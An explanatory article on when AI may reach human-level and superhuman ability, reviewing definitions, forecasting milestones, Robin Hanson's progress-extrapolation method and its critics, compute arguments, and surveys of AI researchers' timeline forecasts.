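# Human-level and superhuman AI: how soon, and whether replacement by machines is inevitable

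## What human-level and superhuman AI mean

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. Superhuman AI would do it better, and superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI already beats every person at some tasks but does worse than ordinary people at others. Forecasters disagree by decades, and a few by centuries, about when it will match people at the remaining tasks. They call such a forecast a timeline, and usually give the year by which they think a specific milestone has a 50% chance of being reached.

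How soon AI will match the human mind is a separate question from whether machines must then replace people in work, in control of society or in existence, though the two are often raised together. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in a 2017 essay against what he calls the myth of superhuman AI, reports that audiences most often ask him whether AI will grow so much smarter than us that it takes all our jobs and resources, and humans go extinct. He also recalls a panel of nine prominent figures who agreed that superhuman intelligence was "inevitable and not far away". "Not far away" is about timing, while "inevitable" could mean certain if AI development continues, or certain whatever people decide. In either sense, the panel's claim is about the machines' arrival and leaves open what people would then hand over to them.

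### What counts as matching a human mind

People who expect AI to match the "design" of a human mind may mean any of three things. The simplest is equal performance, where the machine does every task as well as a person does, by whatever means. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises his definition, partly because it leaves out physical tasks such as moving about.

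A stricter test is whether the machine has the same range of abilities as people, working together as ours do. It would learn on the job, retain what it learned, apply it to new problems, perceive its surroundings and pursue goals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides this range into ten faculties: perception, generation (speech, text, movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tests to a system and to a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, then calculating what share of the people the system beats on each faculty. The tests measure only what a system accomplishes, so its inner workings don't have to resemble a brain's.

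The most literal reading of "human-level AI" is a copy of the brain running on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, guessed that such "emulations" were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. He wrote when GPT-3 was in the news, and language models have improved a lot since. Kevin Kelly doubts that anyone could copy human thought affordably. He argues that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, so a mind that thinks like ours at our speed would need something close to living tissue, and having a baby would be cheaper. Even if he is right, his argument applies only to emulation. A machine can outperform a person without thinking like one, much as aeroplanes (Kelly's own example) fly without flapping their wings.

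Equal performance and equal faculties are harder to separate. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage. Workarounds may make up for much of a missing faculty, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), lists continual learning as one of two limits of current AI that he finds plausible. He suggests that companies could automate AI research without it, by retraining models often, giving them huge file systems to work from and pooling what every deployed copy learns. Such a system might do a researcher's job years before it learned the way a researcher does.

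Mathematics is a good example of how lopsided an AI system's abilities can be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. He had found it working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that the proof had passed several proof-checkers.

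That same month Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave leading models, Claude among them, 544 elementary questions. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when the researchers scored groups of four closely related questions and passed a model on a group only if it answered all four correctly four times over. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less there than on text.

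This result is easy to overinterpret. The team picked questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, and people answered them only once, not four times. They scored 90.8%, so the best models beat them on a single try. Still, the exam shows that the models' enormous lead in mathematics shrinks to a few points on elementary tasks, and that they succeed less reliably than a single score suggests.

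Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the field's common and loosely used name for human-level AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures it by ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total, and sets the pass mark at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A system could score 90% on this scheme and still be unable to store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging for that reason, arguing that general intelligence should require competence in every essential faculty. An earlier Google DeepMind scheme, summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), avoids this problem by grading performance and generality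 separately. It rates AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a "virtuoso" in performance (the 99th percentile of skilled adults) and narrow in generality.

### The milestones, from easiest to hardest

"Human-level" is too vague for forecasting, so most forecasters rely on a few milestones defined by two groups. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, defines two milestones covering all human labour in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a series of milestones that begins inside AI companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the current wording of the definition of a superhuman AI researcher.

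| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire programming staff | Programming |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Roughly: make a company prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI | AI research |
| Human-level AI | Do roughly everything a human mind can do | Cognitive |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Cognitive |
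| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | All, manual work included |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people | All, manual work included |
| Superintelligence | Be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Cognitive |

The AI Futures Project gives a test for several of these. TED-AI, for instance, is a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it were dropped into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. For superintelligence, the group defines "much better" than the best humans as a gap twice as large as the one between the best humans and the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best person at some task is four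 standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence must be twelve above.

Only part of this order follows from the definitions. A SAR must also be an automated coder, and a superintelligence also qualifies as TED-AI. But superintelligence covers only thinking, while HLMI includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing and must also be cheap, so AI could far surpass every scientist and still not qualify as HLMI because robots lagged. In 2023 the surveyed researchers put HLMI at 2047 and full automation of labour at 2116, though it is hard to see which occupation could be left over once machines do every task better. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, points out that occupations are bundles of tasks. It suggests that respondents may picture people staying on in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought the questions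 through. Any who did picture such jobs overlooked AI Impacts' instruction to disregard advantages that come simply from being human, such as acceptance on a jury.

### Feasibility and adoption

The same instruction includes the line "Think feasibility, not adoption". The definition of full automation of labour likewise requires only that machines "could be built". When AI Impacts asked about 39 narrower tasks, it counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to.

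So a forecast of HLMI for 2047 is a forecast about what machines could do by then, and at what price. A machine that costs more than a worker does not count. The forecast does not cover whether customers want the machine, whether the law lets it practise medicine, how long a firm takes to reorganise around it, or whether a government forbids it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise do not offer their own score as a direct predictor of automation or of how AI spreads through the economy. Arguing from a timeline that machines will replace people therefore requires a separate argument that they will be adopted.

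### What a median date leaves out

The 2047 figure comes from an average of all the respondents' forecasts, rather than from a typical researcher's answer. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half for its chance of existing within 10, 20 and 40 years. It fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three answers, averaged all 1,714 curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. If half of a group were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2035 and the other half were certain of 2135, their average would stay at 50% for the century in between. Any year in that century would qualify as the median, even one in which nobody expected HLMI to arrive.

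One forecaster's median can leave out nearly as much. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Although he has since moved his forecasts much earlier, the December dates show how lopsided a forecast can be, with five years between the first two and more than fifty between the last two. Because the late tail is so long, the single most likely year comes well before the median. The scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) caused confusion because its title names the year its authors then thought most likely rather than their median. They later added a note explaining that their medians had been somewhat later.

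Forecasters also make assumptions about what people will do. AI Impacts told respondents to suppose that science continues "without major negative disruption". Lifland and colleagues' newest dates apply only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down, so citing such dates as evidence that nobody will slow it down would be circular.

### Whether there is a scale at all

Kevin Kelly argues, more basically, that "human-level" marks no point on a scale because intelligence has no single scale. Zoologists have no measurement that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could, but is less intelligent in other ways. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly sees the human mind as one peculiar set of abilities that evolved for survival on this planet,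 not as a general intelligence. He expects AIs to surpass us in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better", because every design involves trade-offs. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the related, more formal argument that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools, and agree so little on which tasks to count.

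The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He noted that playing centre field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than he is because each of them beats him at every skill. One mind can exceed another in the same way, even if no single scale measures intelligence. Felten does concede to Kelly that machines would then pass us in one dimension after another, not all at once. The appeal to trade-offs is weaker than it looks. It gives a reason to think that an all-purpose machine will lose to specialised ones, but human-level AI only has to keep up with people, who are subject to trade-offs too.

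Milestones defined by tasks avoid most of the remaining problems. It is possible to determine whether AI can do 95% of remote jobs even if nobody ever agrees on what intelligence is. The choice of tasks is a convention, and a different choice gives a different date, but once a forecaster has fixed the list, the date has a definite meaning. The drawback is that an AI's performance on the listed tasks may be a poor guide to its performance on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can achieve skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. That may not matter much for forecasting effects on employment, but it matters a good deal for predicting whether a machine will cope with a problem nobody thought to include.

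### The spread of views

Lifland and colleagues think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2033, on a definition that includes some robotics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put HLMI at 2047. Hanson, in the GPT-3 era, put human-level AI at about 2150. He had earlier extrapolated from researchers' sense of progress in their own fields and estimated two to four centuries or more.

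## Estimates from how far each research field has come

Hanson got his figure of two to four centuries by estimating how far AI research had come in a known time and assuming the rest would proceed at the same pace. He did AI research for nine years before turning to economics, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI, his old speciality. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that this field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability over the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

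Over the next five years he asked experts in other subfields the same question when he met them at talks and workshops. They compared where their subfield stood twenty years earlier with where it would have to be to match people, and estimated what share of that distance it had covered since. This share is the subfield's fractional progress. He wanted answers about each field "as it was conceived twenty years ago", because people looking back can redefine a field to fit whatever succeeded.

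### The sum and the sample

If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in 20 years, a straight line gives 20/*f* years for the whole distance, including the 20 already past. At 5% that is 400 years, with 380 to go. At 10% it is 200 years, with 180 to go. The result is therefore very sensitive to small differences in *f*. Two people who say 5% and 10% may both mean only "not very far", but their estimates differ by 200 years.

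AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers Hanson collected up to 2017. The last column below applies the straight-line extrapolation to each answer.

| Subfield | Expert, year | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
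| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | No answer | None |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Early vision in humans | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower | 380 |
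| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson concluded that at this rate half of the subfields would need "about two to four centuries" to reach human level. He thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer, because it would need human-level ability in most subfields, not just half.

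The answers are less precise than the arithmetic suggests. Cardie's and Kautz's estimates for language differed by a factor of two. Rossi saw constraint reasoning as 10% further along than twenty years before, and slowing, while Faltings and Kautz thought machines had already matched people at constraint satisfaction, a closely related field, two decades earlier. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand the eye and brain rather than how well machines see.

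Everyone who answered in 2012 saw a steady pace, but the last three people to comment on pace, in 2015 and 2016, all saw acceleration within the previous two to five years. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, became the main approach in much of AI during those years, and a twenty-year average obscures such a recent change.

### Why Hanson trusts veterans

AI researchers who are asked directly for a date typically say human-level AI is 40 or 50 years off. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson accepts that they answer this way but gives those answers less weight because they change with the wording of the question. Researchers give dates roughly twice as far away when asked about most people losing their jobs as when asked about computers doing almost everything.

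His explanation comes from construal-level theory, a psychological theory of how people think about near and distant things. People rely confidently on simple theories when they think about something abstract and distant, but notice the obstacles when it is close. His example is that people readily predict a happy marriage but are much less sure that their current relationship will last the week. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one set of AI problems thinks about AI as something close, and knows which of those problems are still unsolved. Outsiders tend to see a machine win at Go and assume the rest will soon follow, much as people in the 1960s supposed that a machine able to play chess could do anything.

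This is a reasonable case for asking veterans what has happened, but a weaker one for extrapolating from their answers. Hanson himself said that past experience is a guide only if the field stays in "a similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives.

### A mass of detail

Hanson also holds a view of minds that would make slow, steady progress likely. In a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he compares brains with ecosystems, cities and economies, complex systems in which "architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail". His evidence is that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in sixty years of research, that new designs had become rare, and that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates. People are also bad at most mental tasks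 that their ancestors had no use for, as one would expect if the mind were a collection of special-purpose tools.

In the interview he extends the point to tools in general. Most of the value in what a worker or a company knows lies in many narrow skills rather than a few general ones, and he sees no reason for intelligence to be different. He doubted that researchers could reproduce everything an insect does, even with as much hardware as an insect has, because an insect copes with so many small, messy problems. If he is right, human-level AI will require thousands of pieces rather than a single discovery, and researchers' pace so far is a fair guide to how long the rest will take. He uses the same view to argue against sudden jumps in AI.

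Muehlhauser calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of such jumps, but he agreed with a reader who had checked the book's references and found them weaker than its assertions. Hanson's argument also has a gap. A mind may well be a mass of detail, but people may not have to put that detail in by hand. Language models have a fairly uniform architecture and learn an enormous amount of detail from their training data. So Hanson could be right about what minds consist of and still badly wrong about how long it takes to build one.

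### The same question, put to more people

AI Impacts included a version of Hanson's question in its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, asking what share of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they started working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers in a straight line, counts the years from 2020, and takes the median. It excludes 2016 respondents who thought their field had already reached human level, which leaves 107 of 111 answers.

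| Respondents | Number | Median years to go, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

The two medians differ by a factor of ten, though both come from the same method. Respondents' experience explains part of the gap. Hanson suggested this because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field, and the 2016 estimates do get steadily longer with respondents' years of experience.

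The reason experience should matter is less clear. Most of the progress may have been recent. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in one decade and 10% in the next. A veteran of both decades has seen 12% in twenty years and, assuming a constant pace, would estimate that 147 years remain. A colleague who arrived at the start of the second decade would estimate 88 years. Both have reported accurately what they saw, but the newcomer's estimate is the better forecast if the faster pace lasts. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating, compared with four of the nine people in Hanson's sample who commented on pace. Alternatively, as AI Impacts also suggests, newcomers may overrate the progress they have lived through, in which case the veterans' longer estimates are more trustworthy.

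Experience cannot explain the whole gap, because even the answers of the 20-year veterans in the 2016 survey imply 142 years, not 372. The two groups also worked in different subfields. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as their area, and that survey reached only machine-learning researchers. If human-level AI needs subfields outside machine learning, the 2016 figures are too short.

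Chance may matter as much as any of this. The 142 years come from eight people. The 372 years come from Hanson's survey, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in a review of older surveys, listed among those that had no objective rule for choosing respondents. It described his respondents as people he "happened to ask".

The 2016 answers also seem inconsistent. Answers from researchers who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32 years to human level, while answers from those who named a narrower area implied 44, though the whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do. The most likely explanation is that many respondents were reporting a general impression of progress, which Hanson designed his question to avoid.

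### What the straight line assumes about computing

A straight line through the past carries forward whatever drove the progress. In the twenty years before Hanson began asking, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. Mark Xu, working from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, asked what it would mean for that kind of growth to continue for another 372 years. The calculation measures computing in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and it takes four steps:

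1. The world economy has grown by about 3.5% a year. Over 372 years that multiplies it by more than 10⁵ (a hundred thousand), and spending on the largest AI training run grows as much if it keeps the same share of the economy.
2. The price of computing has fallen tenfold about every 7.7 years. In 372 years there is room for 48 such falls, so each dollar buys 10⁴⁸ times as much.
3. Together these multiply the computing available for one training run by about 10⁵³.
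4. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run in the 2390s would therefore use about 10⁷⁶.

That figure, 10⁷⁶ FLOP, is vastly more than any plausible estimate of the computation in the whole of evolution. It is also more than conventional computers could have performed with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth, even at the physical limit of their efficiency. Since evolution produced human minds with far less, human-level AI cannot require that much computation, and an argument that implies it does must contain a mistake.

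Computing will hit physical limits long before the 2390s. If AI progress depends on growth in computing, an early end to that growth would delay human-level AI even further, perhaps forever, although human brains already achieve that level of intelligence on very little power.

The same calculation for the 142-year figure gives about 10⁴³ FLOP, which Xu and Shulman thought more arguable but still extremely high. For several years before the calculation, the computing used for the largest models had grown about tenfold a year, mostly because companies were spending more, and that growth cannot continue for thirty years. Shorter estimates that extend progress from this period in a straight line may therefore be too early, unless progress speeds up for other reasons.

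Xu and Shulman accept the experts' answers but drop the assumption that progress is linear. They give the example of a savings account in which one dollar grows at 10% a year. It takes about 217 years to reach $1 billion, a tenth of the $10 billion goal, and only 24 more to reach the goal. Hanson's formula, applied at the $1 billion mark, would give another 1,957 years, because a tenth of the distance took 217 years and the formula scales that up to 2,174 for the whole.

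The saver should have measured progress by how many times the money had grown tenfold. On that scale, $10 is a tenth of the way to $10 billion and $100,000 is halfway. A straight-line projection from any point then gives the right answer.

Hanson and his critics disagree about what an expert's "5%" measures. If it counts tenfold increases in computation, extrapolating in a straight line is sound, and human-level AI would need something like 10⁷⁶ FLOP. If it measures something that grows exponentially, like a bank balance earning compound interest, most of the visible progress comes at the end, and 5% could mean that human-level AI is near. Xu and Shulman think the second reading is closer to the truth. They point out that evolution had used more than 99% of its time before chimpanzees appeared, yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as nine-tenths of the way to a human.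 The absurdity of 10⁷⁶ FLOP refutes only the first reading. It does not show how sharply progress speeds up near the end, so it cannot replace 372 years with a better number.

### Whether computing was the bottleneck

A defender of the long forecast can reply that a lack of computing never held these fields back. In 2012 nobody would have known how to build a human-level mind even with unlimited computing. If progress depended on ideas, and ideas come at a roughly steady rate, then the remaining ideas will take 372 years. The 10⁷⁶ FLOP would be available by then, but AI would not need it. This reply has force because the reductio works only if growth in computing produced a large part of the progress that the experts reported.

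Hanson is poorly placed to give it, however, because he already treats progress as a product of growing resources. In the *Age of Em* passage about capable detail, he writes that progress in algorithms "seems driven by hardware progress". Elsewhere he has suggested that this is because better hardware lets researchers try out more ideas. He has also measured the distance to human-level AI as about twenty doublings of the world economy over three centuries, and inferred that AI would arrive much sooner if the economy began to double every month.

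The supply of ideas also doesn't have to stay steady. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, commented under Muehlhauser's post in 2016 that once AI visibly began to work, it would attract money and talent, which would speed up the results and so attract more money. He compared it to aviation, which attracted almost no investment before 1910 but had scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. He thought something similar was starting to happen in AI.

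Later experience favours the view that progress comes from more computing, but does not settle the matter. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that the four drivers of progress he identified in March 2025 have all kept working. They are initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. The first three are largely ways of turning more computing into better performance, but each also had to be invented, so they are also consistent with the view that progress comes from new ideas. They do not resemble the patient assembly of thousands of unrelated parts.

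### The original fields in 2026

Hanson's respondents named particular fields, so the straight-line extrapolation can be checked against progress in each. It implies that by 2026 analogical reasoning should have covered about 8.5% of the distance from its 1992 starting point to human level, language about 33% on Cardie's estimate, and robotic grasping less than 2%.

Melanie Mitchell's own work on analogy in the 1990s used letter puzzles, such as "if *a* becomes *ab*, what should *z* become?" A language model from the GPT-3 era, with no special training for these puzzles, solved nine out of ten picked at random. Its one miss was the puzzle above, where it answered *zb* and the tester expected *zy*, and it is debatable whether that is a mistake. Hanson wanted to judge fields as people conceived of them at the start of the period, so letter puzzles are a fair test, though analogy covers much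 more than strings of letters and ten puzzles are a small sample. If the field had covered a twelfth of its distance, its standard problems should not have been nearly solved.

The forecast for language failed by a wider margin. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, agreed with Cardie that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but he thought machines still had far to go in answering deeper questions. By November 2026, as Williams reported, Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the models' errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were mostly failures of visual perception. Models still make mistakes with text, but it would be hard to argue that machines have covered only a third of the distance to human ability with language.

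Robotic grasping has plainly not kept pace with language. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem but still unloads his own dishwasher. This is only an anecdote, and it may reflect the price of robots as much as their ability. Still, a reliable, affordable robot that could handle wet dishes in an ordinary kitchen would be widely known. Dollar's "under 1%" was probably too low to extrapolate from, since he noted at the time that progress in grasping was speeding up.

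So the method was badly wrong in fields where training on huge amounts of data turned out to work, and may have been more accurate in fields where such training has not worked yet. How much this supports a timeline of centuries depends on the milestone. Robotic grasping matters a great deal to forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, which includes manual work, but hardly at all to forecasts of AI that does cognitive work. Slow progress in a few fields could delay high-level machine intelligence for a long time.

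### Hanson's later forecasts

In the 2019 interview, Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He later gave a median date of 2150. That forecast is undated, but he probably made it in 2021 or 2022, because he named GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the demonstrations then in the news and did not mention ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it.

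By then Hanson was relying on a different measure, how much the economy pays for different contributions. It pays far more for human workers than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. AI's share had long been tiny and was rising very slowly, and he saw no reason to worry about AI displacing people until that share became large. Personal experience also influenced him. In 1983, impressive demonstrations persuaded him that human-level AI was near, and he gave up his physics degree to work on it. He had since come to think that such demonstrations appear every decade and that people are bad at judging what they mean.

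Hanson still used the economic measure in July 2024, when he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. In Shapira's edited transcript, *Robin Hanson AI x risk debate highlights and analysis*, Hanson says the most relevant question is what percentage of jobs AI can do more cheaply than people. Shapira asked whether people might still be better than AI at some jobs in 2100, and Hanson replied that this was "not at all crazy". That is a weaker claim than a median of 2150, because it would be true even if AI did nearly all work by the 2040s, as long as people were still better at a few jobs in 2100.

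Shapira objected that the share of jobs lags behind what machines can do. He said driverless cars were handling increasingly difficult situations in San Francisco but had so far displaced few drivers. AI's share of pay has a further weakness as a measure of ability, because it depends on price. If AI learns to do a hundred-dollar task for a few cents, it takes over the whole task but its earnings barely rise.

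## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public

Most published timelines come from asking researchers directly, though Hanson gives little weight to the dates they name this way. Surveys can show which dates informed people find plausible, how much they disagree, and how easily their answers change, but they can't establish when human-level AI will arrive.

### The 2012–13 poll

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom polled 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". This was looser than the definition AI Impacts later used, because the machine did not have to do every task, or do any of them cheaply. They then asked respondents to assume that HLMI existed and estimate the chance that superintelligence,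 meaning a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, would follow within two years and within thirty.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
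| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 is the same as the median for participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. The median for every other group was eight to ten years later. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that people who specialise in building general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early, and that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI.

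Müller and Bostrom summarised the other result as superintelligence arriving less than 30 years after HLMI. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. If the chance rises in a straight line between those points, it passes 50% after about 19 years. The most cited authors put the chance within thirty years at only 50%.

The figures leave out some people who thought the whole idea mistaken. Seven respondents said there would never be a 50% chance of HLMI, and Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers from the averages. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether other non-respondents shared his view, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 of them. Three replied, two with earlier dates than their group's median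 and one with a later date. Three replies are too few to show anything, and the people who object most are unlikely to give in to a personal request.

A different audience had given very different answers six years earlier. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

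### Researchers' dates from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts and its collaborators wrote to everyone who had published at leading conferences, so that their results would not depend on who attended a particular meeting. For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), they contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061.

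Other surveys from this period gave similar dates. The median was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his robotics experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed AI researchers in late 2019 and reported a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that can do every or almost every human task. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in the summer of 2022 and also got 2060.

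The 50% date then moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year. The new date comes from an October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those contacted. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. The team also widened the sample from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest.

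Researchers' views on what happens after HLMI barely changed over the same years. In all three AI Impacts surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both 2022 and 2023. These answers support a gap of decades more than one of months, though the respondents mostly expected HLMI itself to be decades away.

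The apparent stability around 2060 may conceal a lot of noise. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. These respondents' combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for even this 14-year shift to be statistically significant.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how much "human-level" has to include. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years.

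### Every task and every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys contain a much stranger gap, between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. Grace and colleagues randomly chose which respondents to ask about HLMI, meaning machines can do every task, and which to ask about full automation of labour, meaning they can do every occupation. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, and the two groups' combined dates were 69 years apart.

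| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Since occupations are made up of tasks, the dates should be nearly the same. Respondents were randomly assigned a question, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from one group being more optimistic. The gap is five times as large as the shift that followed ChatGPT.

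Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. That difference could explain the gap only if researchers expected a disruption severe enough to delay AI by decades.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will naturally give a late date for all jobs, while someone asked about "every task" has no particular task in mind. This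 fits Hanson's argument that people notice obstacles only when they think about something concrete.

Respondents may also have answered a different question from the one asked. They were told to consider only feasibility, but the phrase "full automation of labour" may have made them think of companies actually replacing their staff, or of physical work that they forgot when thinking about tasks.

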